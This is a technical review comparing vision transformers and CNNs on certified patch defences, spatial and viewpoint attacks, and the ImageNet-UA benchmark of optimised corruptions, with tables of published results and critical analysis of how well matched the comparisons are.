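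Chen and colleagues found that a CNN could even outperform a vision transformer. They fine-tuned for 120 epochs and let each copy vote for any class whose score passed a threshold. Against 2% patches, with the best strip width for each network, ViT-S certified 28.6% of images and ResNet-50 certified 24.7%. Of two larger networks of almost the same size, ViT-B certified 31.9% and ResNeXt-101, a CNN, certified 36.7%. On the small images of CIFAR-10, however, ViT-B certified 70.8% against 4×4 patches, while ResNeXt-101 certified 60.7%.

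Using ViT-B with 19-pixel strips, Salman and colleagues certified 38.3% of ImageNet images against 2% patches, while Chen and colleagues certified only 28.7%. Differences in training and the voting rule thus changed the result by almost ten points, about as much as ViT-B's lead over Wide ResNet-101-2 in the table.

Chen and colleagues then trained the ViTs to fill in the hidden parts of an image. In the first stage, the network sees about 60% of an image and predicts the tokens of the whole image. In the second, it sees 30% and predicts 60%, and in the third, it sees one strip and predicts the surrounding 30%. They also restricted attention to the tokens within each strip. Together these changes raised ViT-B from 31.9% to 41.7%, five points above ResNeXt-101. They did not train ResNeXt-101 this way, so the result doesn't show that attention alone explains the lead.

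### Covering the patch instead

Newer defences hide much less of the image. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, place black squares so that at least one of them covers the patch completely, wherever it is. For a 32×32 patch they use 36 masks of 64×64 pixels. The defence works in two rounds:

1. It applies each mask separately and classifies the 36 copies. If all the labels agree, it returns that label.
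2. If they disagree, it takes each copy with a minority label and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If the label never changes, it returns that label.
3. If no minority label passes this test, it returns the majority label from the first round.

The proof requires the network to classify the clean image correctly under every pair of masks, 666 combinations in all. If the first mask covers the patch, none of its second-round copies contain the attacker's pixels, so the correct label passes. If the first mask misses the patch, one of the second masks covers it and restores the correct label, so a wrong label cannot pass.

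Against patches covering 2% of an ImageNet image, this defence certified 62.1% of images for ViT-B/16, 53.0% for ResNetV2-50 and 53.8% for ResMLP-S24, which has no attention. Clean accuracy with the defence was 83.9%, 81.6% and 79.4%, respectively. The ViT's nine-point lead over the ResNet is hard to attribute to attention, because ViT-B has more than three times as many parameters. The guarantee covers only the patches that the masks are designed for. On a sample of 500 images, certified accuracy was 63.2% against one 2% patch but 45.8% against two 1% patches, even with masks designed for two.

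*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023) keeps this certificate but changes how the networks are trained. Xiang and colleagues had fine-tuned on images with two randomly placed masks. Saha and colleagues instead searched for the pair of masks that raised the network's loss most, much as adversarial training searches for harmful pixels. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent, with random masks before each arrow and worst-case masks after it.

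| Network | 1% patch | 2% patch | 3% patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 59.2 → 63.9 | 54.3 → 58.9 | 50.9 → 56.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 63.1 → 66.5 | 58.3 → 61.8 | 55.0 → 59.4 |
| ViT-B/16 | 65.2 → 65.6 | 61.2 → 63.1 | 58.1 → 62.3 |

Training with better masks helps every network, and the CNNs gain the most against 1% and 2% patches. Against 2% patches, ViT-B's lead over ResNetV2-50 falls from 6.9 points to 4.2, and its lead over ConvNeXt-T falls from 2.9 to 1.3. Against 1% patches, ConvNeXt-T moves ahead of ViT-B, despite being about a third of its size. ViT-B keeps a lead of 2.9 points against 3% patches, where the masks are largest. This may reflect an advantage in handling large masked areas, but the networks also differ in size, and Saha and colleagues did not match their pretraining.

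Training with masks matters even more for a network that has never done it. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) applied PatchCleanser to two CNNs that classify road signs. With ordinary training, the defence certified 1.7% of images for a wide CNN and 4.8% for ResNet-50. Training with masks raised these figures to 53.5% and 60.0%. Both gains exceed 50 points and are far larger than any gap between a ViT and a CNN in the ImageNet comparisons, though they come from one training run per setting.

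The clearest architectural advantage of ViTs is therefore speed, since they can drop hidden tokens. They appear to be at most a few points more accurate than CNNs that also have suitable training, and part of that difference could come from pretraining.

### Why a fragile network can be easier to certify

DeiT-S can have higher certified accuracy than ResNet-50 even though a one-token patch fooled it twice as often, because the two tests require different abilities. An undefended network must resist pixels chosen to mislead it. Under a voting or masking defence, the proof depends on how the network classifies clean images with parts missing. DeiT-S also did better than ResNet-50 when Gu and colleagues randomly corrupted most of the image, a test closer to what these proofs require. The guarantee applies only to the whole procedure, so the ViT is as easy to fool as before without the vote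 or the masks.

Another approach is to limit how far a patch's influence can spread inside the network. *PatchCURE* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) restricts a ViT's attention to small groups of tokens and applies the masks to its internal features instead of to the image. If each feature depends on a region r pixels wide and neighbouring regions start s pixels apart, a patch of width p can corrupt at most ⌈(p + r − 1)/s⌉ features in each direction. When each group is a single column of tokens, r and s are both 16, so a 32-pixel patch reaches at most three of the 14 columns.

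This restricted ViT runs about as fast as an ordinary one. The convolutional equivalent, BagNet, is a ResNet-50 with many of its filters reduced to a single pixel, and it can be 1.5 times slower than ResNet-50 because its feature maps are larger. Local processing helps protect an undefended CNN from patches, but when the goal is a certificate, adding local processing to a ViT can take less computation.

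### Results since 2025

Recent papers often start with a ViT, which leaves fewer direct comparisons. *MRCert* (2026) uses a ViT because many of the best certified patch defences already do. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses MAE, a ViT pretrained to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The paper's guarantee is weaker because the defence only has to raise an alarm when a patch changes the label, not recover the correct label.

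The highest certified accuracies on ImageNet in a direct comparison come from *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025). Against 2% patches, it reports 75.5% for ViT-B/16 and 69.8% for both ResNetV2-50 and ResMLP-S24. The defence uses one round of masks, arranged so that exactly six of them cover any possible patch. If the labels for the masked images disagree and one class has exactly six votes, the defence returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

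This rule seems to leave a gap in the proof. By the paper's formula, a 32×32 patch requires 1,176 masked copies, and the patch is completely hidden in only six of them. Suppose those six are labeled "dog". If an attacker can get one more copy labeled "dog" and the other 1,169 labeled "cat", no class has exactly six votes, so the majority label "cat" wins. Correct labels on the clean image do not rule this out.

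Xiang and colleagues added PatchCleanser's second round because an attacker can manipulate every copy in which the patch is visible. An older one-round defence that only detects attacks reached 74.3% in their tests, close to the 75.5% that Lyu and colleagues report for recovering the correct label. Until someone closes the gap, the two-round defence's 62.1% and 63.1% are the safer figures for ViT-B against 2% patches.

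## Do rotations, warps and changes of viewpoint favour either design?

Spatial attacks rotate, shift or warp a picture, or show the object from another viewpoint, rather than adding new pixels as a patch attack does. ViTs and ResNets do about equally well under worst-case rotations and shifts. Warps give no consistent ranking, and unusual viewpoints fool transformers less often than CNNs. However, matched comparisons are scarce, and in the best-matched one, two adversarially trained networks differed by only 2.5 points under a warping attack.

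### Searching over turns and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, studied the simplest spatial attack. It turns the image by an angle θ about its centre and then shifts it by (δu, δv), which moves the pixel at (u, v) to

u′ = u cos θ − v sin θ + δu

v′ = u sin θ + v cos θ + δv

The attacker controls only three numbers, so trying a whole grid of values is practical. Engstrom and colleagues tried 31 angles of up to 30°, with five horizontal and five vertical shifts of up to 24 pixels on a 299-pixel image. Searching all 775 combinations for each image cut the accuracy of a standard ResNet-50 on ImageNet from 76.0% to 31.4%.

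Gradients, the main tool of other white-box attacks, hardly help in finding damaging rotations and shifts. Two hundred gradient steps left accuracy at 63.1%, while a single random rotation and shift left it at 63.4%. Taking the worst of ten random tries left it at 47.8%. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against angle and shift and found many low peaks where a gradient search can get stuck. They suspect it has trouble escaping because it has so few directions to move in. For this network, a test that relied on gradients would have overstated robustness by more than 30 points.

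### What each design does with a shift

Convolutions in a CNN are exactly translation equivariant only when they move one pixel at a time, and only away from the borders. Layers that skip positions break this equivariance. For example, keeping the larger value of each non-overlapping pair in the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 gives 0 1 0. Shifting the row one pixel to the right, to 0 0 0 1 1 0, gives 0 1 1, which is not a shifted copy of 0 1 0. ResNet-50 halves the resolution of its maps five times, so in general its final maps shift exactly only when the image shifts by a multiple of 2⁵ = 32 pixels.

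In a ViT, the position vectors and the token grid also break the rule. Self-attention alone does not depend on the order of the tokens, so without position vectors, shifting the image by a whole token would leave the class token unchanged, except for effects at the borders. A shift smaller than a token changes the content of the tokens.

Neither design is immune to small shifts, and neither has built-in protection against rotation. How much protection they learn depends on training. The table gives Engstrom and colleagues' results for ResNet-50, as accuracy in per cent.

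| Training | Clean | Worst shift | Worst rotation | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without random crops | 70.8 | 45.2 | 34.2 | 16.5 |
| Standard, with random crops | 76.0 | 60.4 | 45.0 | 31.4 |
| Random rotations and shifts added | 66.0 | 45.7 | 47.3 | 32.9 |
| Worst of ten random rotations and shifts | 76.1 | 61.2 | 61.1 | 52.8 |

Training with random rotations barely helps against the worst combination and lowers clean accuracy by ten points. Training on the worst of ten tries adds 21 points without a comparable loss of clean accuracy. Within one architecture, results vary by 36 points depending on training alone.

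### Is shift invariance itself a weakness?

Benz, Ham and colleagues suggest in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs* (2021) that a CNN's insensitivity to position may make it easier to fool. They trained three small networks, each with just under five million parameters, to tell apart two images, one of a vertical black stripe on a grey background and the other of a horizontal one. They attacked the networks with C&W and DDN, which are designed to find the smallest pixel change that succeeds. The table gives the L2 norm of the changes.

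| Network | C&W | DDN |
|---|---|---|
| CNN | 12.55 | 17.36 |
| Fully connected network | 25.06 | 25.39 |
| ViT | 27.82 | 59.99 |

The changes that fooled the CNN were stripes repeated across the whole image, while those that fooled the fully connected network were mainly a single stripe in the centre. If a network recognises a stripe anywhere, the attacker can spread the perturbation over many positions. Suppose the network adds up the evidence from N separate positions, and the attacker needs a total stripe strength of c. One stripe of strength c has an L2 norm proportional to c, while N stripes of strength c/N have a combined norm proportional to √(N · (c/N)²) = c/√N. Four positions would halve the norm, which is about the gap between the CNN and the fully connected network under C&W.

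This argument has limited scope because it concerns added pixels. A network that recognises a stripe anywhere should be *harder* to fool by moving the stripe. The two attacks' results for the ViT also differ by a factor of two. Both attacks look for the smallest change, so the value of 59.99 mainly reflects a poor search by DDN on that model.

The pattern largely disappears on photographs. In the same paper, the C&W attack needed a change of 0.371 to fool ResNet-50 and 0.375 to fool Mixer-B/16, whose token-mixing weights are each tied to a fixed position. If shift invariance were the main reason CNNs are fragile, the Mixer should have been clearly harder to fool. Among ViTs trained on ImageNet alone, the attack needed a change of 0.408 for ViT-B/16 but only 0.335 for the larger ViT-L/16. Benz and colleagues call the link to shift invariance vague.

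### Rotation and translation, head to head

Bhojanapalli and colleagues ran the grid search on both designs, using 1,000 ImageNet images, shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30°. They thought that large, non-overlapping tokens might make ViTs sensitive to shifts smaller than a token. All the networks lost accuracy, but ViTs with 16-pixel tokens mostly kept their ranking relative to the ResNets. ViTs with 32-pixel tokens lost much more accuracy than comparable ResNets.

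Misalignment with the token grid cannot fully explain that weakness. Misalignment is greatest when an image shifts by half a token, and the attack could shift images that far for both kinds of ViT, by 8 pixels for one and 16 for the other. Larger tokens also give the network only a quarter as many tokens, and this coarser division may cause the weakness.

The comparison tested nine shifts in each direction, four pixels apart, so it left out shifts of one to three pixels. ViT-B has 86 million parameters, while the ResNets on either side of it in size have 45 million and 207 million. The two families share pretraining datasets, but their weights come from two separate papers, so their training recipes may differ. Training changed ResNet-50's results substantially in Engstrom and colleagues' tests, so a tie between separately trained models is weak evidence that the architectures are equally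 robust.

### Warping the image

The Elastic attack in the ImageNet-UA benchmark lets each pixel move separately. Kaufmann and colleagues adapted it from *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples*. A displacement field V holds two numbers for each of the 224×224 positions, and the warped image is

x′(i, j) = x((i, j) + V(i, j)), with ‖V‖₂ ≤ ε

The attack passes a Gaussian filter over V, so that neighbouring pixels move together. PGD then adjusts V for 100 steps. Gradients are much more useful here than for rotation, because there are 100,352 numbers to adjust instead of three. People still labelled 92.0% of the warped images correctly, compared with 95.4% of clean ones.

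| Network | Type | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under Elastic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | CNN | 76.1 | 4.4 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | CNN | 78.6 | 17.9 |
| Swin-B | windowed transformer | 85.3 | 31.4 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L | CNN | 87.3 | 39.1 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-H | CNN | 86.3 | 42.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | ViT | 86.1 | 42.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, adversarially trained | CNN | 76.1 | 23.8 |
| ViT-B, adversarially trained | ViT | 76.8 | 26.3 |

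ResNet-50 does far worse than any transformer in the table, but the best CNN scores about the same as the best ViT. Both versions of ConvNeXt-V2, which adds self-supervised pretraining and a new normalisation layer to ConvNeXt, beat Swin-B. The larger trails DINOv2 by 0.1 points, and DINOv2's score may be too high, because plain PGD greatly overstated that model's robustness to L∞ attacks.

Adding CutMix to ResNet-50 makes about five times as much difference as choosing between the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. CutMix alone adds 13.5 points, while only 2.5 points separate the other two models, which have nearly the same size and clean accuracy and were both trained against L∞ changes of 4/255. CutMix pastes rectangles and warps nothing, so its gain here can't come from training on similar images, as its gain against texture patches might. Perhaps it makes the network rely on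 more parts of the object.

A smaller test by Kaufmann and colleagues gives a different ranking. They compared random warps with optimised ones on 1,000 images, using three networks without adversarial training.

| Network | Clean (%) | Random warp (%) | Optimised warp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 75.2 | 62.8 | 22.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | 82.1 | 75.2 | 23.2 |
| ViT-S | 78.5 | 70.2 | 8.2 |

Random warps reduce ViT-S's accuracy less than ResNet-50's, but under optimised warps ViT-S is 14 points less accurate. Gu and colleagues found the same reversal with random damage and optimised patches. ResNet-50 keeps 22.2% accuracy under optimised warps in this smaller test, far more than the 4.4% in the main results, and Kaufmann and colleagues do not explain why. Its average accuracy over the eight core attacks before optimisation is similar in both sets of tests (56.4% and 55.2%), which suggests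 that the smaller test used the same distortion but weaker optimisation. If so, the smaller test shows which network is quicker to fool, and longer optimisation might close the gap.

### Finding the worst camera angle

A rotated picture still shows the same side of the object, but a new viewpoint can hide familiar parts and reveal others. Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, search for the viewpoints that a classifier handles worst. They first take 100 images of an object and train a neural radiance field (NeRF), a network that can render the object from any camera position. Six numbers v then describe the camera, three for its rotation and three for its position. The attack learns a whole distribution p of bad viewpoints, because a photographer cannot reproduce one exact pose:

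maximise over p: E[L(f(R(v)), y)] + λ · H(p)

R(v) is the rendered image, and the entropy H(p) rewards a wider spread of viewpoints. Computing gradients through the renderer would take more than 300 gigabytes of memory, so Dong and colleagues estimate the search direction at each step from the classifier's losses on 50 sampled views.

They attacked ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 on 100 synthetic objects. On ordinary views, the networks had similar accuracy, at 80.7% and 79.3%. The table gives error rates in per cent.

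| Views | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 54.0 | 47.5 |
| Drawn from the learned distribution | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| Centre of the distribution, NeRF image | 98 | 92 |
| Same view of the original object | 91 | 88 |

ViT-B/16 makes fewer errors in every row, by three to seven points. The gap in the last row is only three objects out of 100. In a physical test on ResNet-50 alone, the attack also worked on seven of eight real objects, all but an orange.

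Dong and colleagues then built ImageNet-V from 10,000 views found by attacking ResNet-50. Transformers did best among 40 classifiers, though none reached 50% accuracy. Using a CNN to find the views appears to have put other CNNs at only a small disadvantage. Views found against ResNet-50 fooled six other CNNs in 79% to 87% of cases, DeiT-B in 69% and Swin-B in 60%. Views found against ViT-B/16 fooled the same CNNs in 74% to 83% of cases, and the figures for DeiT-B and Swin-B barely changed. MLP-Mixer did worse than every CNN on both sets of views, so avoiding convolution is not enough to improve robustness.

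*Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) followed with 1,000 objects and ImageNet-V+, a benchmark of about 100,000 images. According to *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), the benchmark's views came from attacks on ViT-B/16, and transformers still did better than CNNs. Both benchmarks come largely from the same researchers, whose listed CNNs range from VGG to EfficientNet but do not include ConvNeXt, which matched the best ViT under warps.

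The transformers' lead also shrinks under a stronger search. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, random views fooled ResNet-50 in 64.1% of cases and Swin-B in 19.9%, a gap of 44 points. ViewFool fooled them in 91.5% and 73.9% of cases, narrowing the gap to 18 points.

### Training on bad viewpoints

Ruan and colleagues also gave ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 the same extra training. They searched for several clusters of adversarial viewpoints per object, mixed images rendered from them with ordinary ImageNet photographs and continued training for 60 epochs. They then tested the networks on objects not used in this training. The table gives accuracy in per cent on the worst viewpoints their own attack found.

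| Extra training images | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 29.1 |
| Common views | 19.3 | 46.5 |
| Random views | 33.5 | 67.3 |
| Adversarial views | 59.6 | 83.1 |

Training on adversarial views raises ResNet-50's accuracy under attack by 51 points, far above that of a ViT without the extra training. But ViT-B/16 gains more from the same training and keeps a lead of 23.5 points. This is the best evidence of a transformer advantage under any spatial attack, because the lead remains when both networks receive the same extra training. However, the networks were unequal from the start, as ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many parameters and scored 92.9% on ordinary photographs of the 100 classes, compared with 85.6% for ResNet-50.

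Gains on rendered objects may also be a poor guide to gains on photographs. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs with unusual viewpoints, the same training raised ResNet-50's accuracy only from 35.9% to 37.4%. Ruan and colleagues report no such test for ViT-B/16, so it is unclear how much of its 23.5-point lead would hold on real photographs.

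## Which holds up better against optimised snow, noise and compression?

Transformers score higher on ImageNet-UA, but much of their lead comes from a few of its attacks. In the most closely matched comparison, Kaufmann and colleagues tested a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B, both adversarially trained against L∞ changes of up to 4/255. The ViT averaged 25.8% accuracy under attack and the ConvNeXt averaged 22.3%, with the JPEG attack accounting for half of that gap. Among networks without adversarial training, the ViT DINOv2 scores highest, while a Swin transformer and a ConvNeXt-V2 of the same size score almost the same as each other.

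### How the attacks work

Kaufmann and colleagues studied how networks cope with attacks that the networks' developers did not foresee. They wrote 19 attacks, 18 of them new, and their rules bar defenders from training on the attacks used in the test. Each attack uses PGD to adjust the hidden settings δ of a visual effect, within a limit on the size of δ.

JPEG compression normally divides an image into 8×8-pixel blocks and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard. It stores the strength of each pattern, rounded to coarse steps. The attack changes these strengths by a limited amount and turns them back into pixels. Since ordinary rounding gives no useful gradient, the attack needs a differentiable version of the process.

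Each pattern covers its whole block, so changes to several patterns can add up at one pixel. If all 64 strengths in a block change by ε, a single pixel can change by about 7ε, even before the decoder rescales the strengths. A JPEG attack can therefore concentrate its changes on a few pixels, which an L∞ attack with the same ε cannot do.

The snow attack starts with a grid that has values at only a few scattered positions. A convolution filter spreads each value into a flake, and the attacker adjusts the values to make individual flakes brighter or dimmer. The limit applies to the Euclidean length of all the values together, so the attacker can choose between a few bright flakes and many faint ones.

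The table lists the eight core attacks at medium strength, which Kaufmann and colleagues use for their main results. The last column gives the share of attacked images that people labelled correctly.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | Limit on δ | People correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | strengths of the wave patterns | L∞, 3/255 | 93.4 |
| Gabor | the sparse grid that generates striped noise | L∞, 0.04 | 93.4 |
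| Kaleidoscope | colours and borders of random polygons | L∞, 0.1 | 93.0 |
| Pixel | degree of pixelation in each block | L2, 5 | 92.6 |
| Elastic | displacement of each pixel | L2, 0.25 | 92.0 |
| Wood | inputs to concentric waves that resemble wood grain | L∞, 0.05 | 91.4 |
| Snow | brightness of each flake | L2, 15 | 90.0 |
| Glitch | shifts of the colour channels inside horizontal bars | L∞, 0.05 | 80.2 |

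The limits are in different units, so a larger number does not mean a stronger attack. To test whether the objects remained recognisable, four people labelled each image by multiple choice, with the option of calling it too corrupted. The majority answer was correct on 95.4% of clean images and, by the paper's average, 91.2% of attacked ones. Glitch was the exception, with 16.0% of its images rated corrupted or ambiguous. Multiple choice is easier than choosing among 1,000 classes, so these percentages are not a fair target for a network, but they show that most of the attacked images still have a clear right answer.

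UA2 is the average accuracy under these eight attacks, so it measures accuracy against an attacker who uses one effect at a time without regard to which works best. An attacker who can pick the most damaging effect for each image does at least as well as the strongest single attack. For the adversarially trained pair, that attack is Kaleidoscope, which reduces accuracy to 8.1% for ViT-B and 2.5% for ConvNeXt-B. Their accuracy against an attacker who chooses the effect per image could be no higher than that.

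### ViT-B against ConvNeXt-B

The two adversarially trained networks have almost the same clean accuracy, so robust accuracy and fooling rate give the same overall ranking. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and a positive difference means the ViT is more accurate.

| Test | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 76.1 | 76.8 | +0.7 |
| L∞ PGD, 4/255 | 58.0 | 57.1 | −0.9 |
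| JPEG | 39.0 | 52.6 | +13.6 |
| Gabor | 12.8 | 19.5 | +6.7 |
| Kaleidoscope | 2.5 | 8.1 | +5.6 |
| Elastic | 23.8 | 26.3 | +2.5 |
| Pixel | 9.7 | 11.9 | +2.2 |
| Glitch | 12.9 | 13.8 | +0.9 |
| Wood | 47.9 | 47.2 | −0.7 |
| Snow | 30.2 | 27.1 | −3.1 |
| UA2 | 22.3 | 25.8 | +3.5 |

ViT-B leads on six of the eight attacks, but nearly all of its advantage comes from JPEG, Gabor and Kaleidoscope. Without those three, ViT-B averages 25.3% and ConvNeXt-B 24.9%. ViT-B is clearly better against optimised compression and striped noise, ConvNeXt-B is somewhat better against snow, and the two are about equal against wood grain.

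Kaleidoscope is weak evidence about optimised attacks, because its polygons do most of their damage before they are optimised. In a smaller test on 1,000 images, polygons with random settings cut accuracy to 6.3% for a standard ResNet-50 and 10.2% for an adversarially trained Swin-S. Optimising the polygons lowered these figures only to 4.3% and 5.1%. ViT-B's lead of 5.6 points may mostly reflect how well it classifies images overlaid with random shapes.

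All these figures come from plain PGD. Under the L∞ attack at 4/255, the stronger APGD suite lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 by 5.1 points more than PGD did. That difference is larger than the UA2 gap between ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B, so a stronger attack could change their ranking if it lowered their accuracy by different amounts. Kaufmann and colleagues tested only one trained copy of each network, so the effect of retraining is unknown.

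### Why compression separates them

The JPEG results of two other networks suggest a reason for the ViT's lead. Kaufmann and colleagues trained one ResNet-50 against L∞ changes of 8/255 and another against L2 changes of length 5. The L∞-trained network was more accurate under an L∞ attack (38.9% against 34.1%), but much less accurate under the JPEG attack (6.9% against 39.7%). Resistance to optimised compression thus seems to go with resistance to L2 attacks, which can also change a few pixels by a large amount.

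Adversarially trained ViTs resist L2 attacks unusually well, even when trained only on L∞ attacks. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) trained a ViT-B and a ConvNeXt-B against L∞ changes of up to 4/255 and tested them with AutoAttack. ConvNeXt-B was 1.5 points ahead under the L∞ attack, but under an L2 attack of radius 2, ViT-B classified 56.3% of images correctly and ConvNeXt-B 49.1%. The ViT's 13.6-point lead on JPEG may also come from its L2 robustness. If so, the JPEG result is less independent evidence for the ViT than its separate place in the benchmark suggests.

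The frequencies a network uses may also matter, since the JPEG attack works directly on them. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) measured this on its benchmark, ARES-Bench, by removing the fine detail from each image with a low-pass filter, then gradually widening the filter until the network gave the right label. Adversarially trained networks needed less fine detail than standardly trained ones.

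That fits the zero or near-zero JPEG scores of most standardly trained networks on ImageNet-UA. An attacker can change fine patterns without making the object hard to recognise, and a network that relies on those patterns will lose the most accuracy. But reliance on fine patterns cannot fully explain the results, because the L∞-trained ResNet-50 also scored badly, and ViT-B beats ConvNeXt-B even though both had adversarial training.

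### Where the two checkpoints came from

The more similarly ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B were trained, the more we can learn about architecture from comparing them. Kaufmann and colleagues cite the papers that released the ordinary ViT and ConvNeXt checkpoints. They give no source for the adversarially trained pair, but the accuracies narrow down which checkpoints they could have used.

| Network | Clean (%) | L∞ at 4/255 (%) | Epochs | Attack steps in training |
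|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B in ImageNet-UA | 76.1 | 58.0, PGD | not stated | not stated |
| ConvNeXt-B, Singh and colleagues | 75.9 | 56.1, AutoAttack | 250 | 2 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ARES-Bench | 76.0 | 55.8, AutoAttack | 300 | 3 |
| ViT-B in ImageNet-UA | 76.8 | 57.1, PGD | not stated | not stated |
| ViT-B, Singh and colleagues | 76.3 | 54.7, AutoAttack | 250 | 2 |

Singh and colleagues used a 5,000-image subset for their own rows and the ARES-Bench row, so differences of about a point from ImageNet-UA mean little. On all 50,000 validation images, Liu and colleagues report 77.1% clean accuracy for the same ConvNeXt-B. Their ViT-B reaches 73.4%, which is too low for it to be the one in ImageNet-UA. Another team's ViT-B has 76.6% clean accuracy after 300 epochs of adversarial training, but Singh and colleagues could not test it further because its weights were unavailable. The ViT-B in ImageNet-UA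 is therefore most likely Singh and colleagues' own, though matching accuracies do not prove it.

If ConvNeXt-B also came from Singh and colleagues, the comparison is a good one. The networks would have 88.8 million and 87.1 million parameters, and both would have started from normally trained weights, followed by 250 epochs of adversarial training with a two-step attack. Both would also have a convolutional stem instead of the usual patchified one. The ViT would then not be a pure ViT, because several overlapping convolutions would process the pixels before the first attention layer.

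The ARES-Bench ConvNeXt-B would be a worse match because it was trained for 50 more epochs and with a three-step attack. It also kept only 44.7% accuracy under the L2 attack, 4.4 points less than the ConvNeXt-B from Singh and colleagues. L2 robustness appears to be linked to JPEG robustness, so choosing the ARES-Bench network could have widened the JPEG gap. The ViT's lead is therefore evidence about architecture only if both checkpoints came from the same team.

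Kaufmann and colleagues also give two limits for ConvNeXt-B's training, 4/255 in one place and 8/255 in another, with the same scores each time. The smaller value is more plausible, because when Singh and colleagues fine-tuned their ConvNeXt-B at 8/255, its clean accuracy fell to 71.7%, well below the 76.1% in ImageNet-UA.

### Networks without adversarial training

Most networks with standard training have no resistance to optimised compression and very little to snow, so their UA2 scores come mainly from the other attacks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for five of the eight attacks.

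| Network | Clean | JPEG | Snow | Gabor | Pixel | Kaleidoscope | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 86.1 | 14.3 | 14.2 | 29.9 | 17.2 | 46.2 | 27.7 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-L | 87.3 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 23.1 | 15.5 | 16.1 | 19.2 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-H | 86.3 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 22.2 | 6.6 | 24.3 | 17.7 |
| Swin-B | 85.3 | 0.0 | 4.3 | 32.0 | 6.9 | 6.0 | 15.2 |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | 78.6 | 0.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
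| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 1.6 |

DINOv2 ViT-L scores higher than even the adversarially trained ViT-B, but the JPEG part of its score is doubtful. Its 14.3% accuracy under the JPEG attack is close to its 15.3% under L∞ PGD, and stronger attacks reduced the latter to zero. If a better JPEG attack did the same, the model's UA2 would fall to 25.9, still well above that of ConvNeXt-V2-L.

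Kaleidoscope contributes more to DINOv2's lead than any other attack. DINOv2 is 30.1 points ahead of ConvNeXt-V2-L on this attack, which accounts for 3.8 points of its 8.5-point lead in UA2. DINOv2 may handle the polygons better, or PGD may have failed to find damaging colours for them.

DINOv2 also has two sets of scores: one list gives 27.7% under the L∞ attack and a UA2 of 27.2, while the detailed results give 15.3% and 27.7. The detailed results are almost certainly right, because the eight separate accuracies average 27.7 and the later AutoAttack test repeats the 15.3%. The list probably has the UA2 score in the L∞ column.

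DINOv2 learned its features through large-scale self-supervised pretraining, which no CNN in the table received, so its lead cannot be credited to attention alone. Swin-B can be compared more closely with a CNN, because Kaufmann and colleagues also tested an 89-million-parameter ConvNeXt-V2, which is about the same size. ConvNeXt-V2 scored 14.9 with 84.9% clean accuracy, and Swin-B scored 15.2 with 85.3%. The first version of ConvNeXt, at the same size but without ConvNeXt-V2's self-supervised pretraining, scored 9.7.

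Swin-B's training data complicates even this near tie. Kaufmann and colleagues label it as an ImageNet-1K network, trained on the usual 1,000-class dataset, but 85.3% looks too high for training on that dataset alone. In ARES-Bench, the similarly sized ConvNeXt-B reached 83.8% with ImageNet-1K and 85.8% after pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has 14 million images. Swin-B in ImageNet-UA was probably pretrained on the larger dataset too, and the label may describe only its final training stage.

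However, extra labelled data does not always improve UA2. A 198-million-parameter ConvNeXt-V2 scored 19.1 with 85.8% clean accuracy, and the version also pretrained on the larger ImageNet scored 19.2 with 87.3%. If Swin-B behaves the same way, which nobody has shown, its pretraining hardly matters for this comparison.

### A smaller test, and effects made for another network

The ranking is different for small networks. In their 1,000-image test, Kaufmann and colleagues attacked three networks with standard training, then tested each one on the attacks made for the others. The table gives mean accuracy over the eight attacks. Cells where the row and column name the same network show its accuracy when attacked using its own weights.

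| Effects optimised for | ResNet-50 | ViT-S | ConvNeXt-V2-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| No network, random settings | 56.4 | 69.2 | 74.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 13.2 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| ViT-S | 43.2 | 6.5 | 67.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | 42.1 | 57.3 | 12.2 |
| Swin-S, adversarially trained | 37.0 | 53.3 | 65.3 |

ViT-S does worst against a white-box attacker, with about half the accuracy of either CNN. It falls well behind ConvNeXt-V2-T under Wood (12.7% against 22.3%), Glitch (0.5% against 7.4%) and Gabor (23.1% against 34.2%). Under Snow, ViT-S scores 0.8% and ConvNeXt-V2-T 0.6%, and under JPEG both score 0%. In the adversarially trained pair, by contrast, the ViT was ahead on both Glitch and Gabor.

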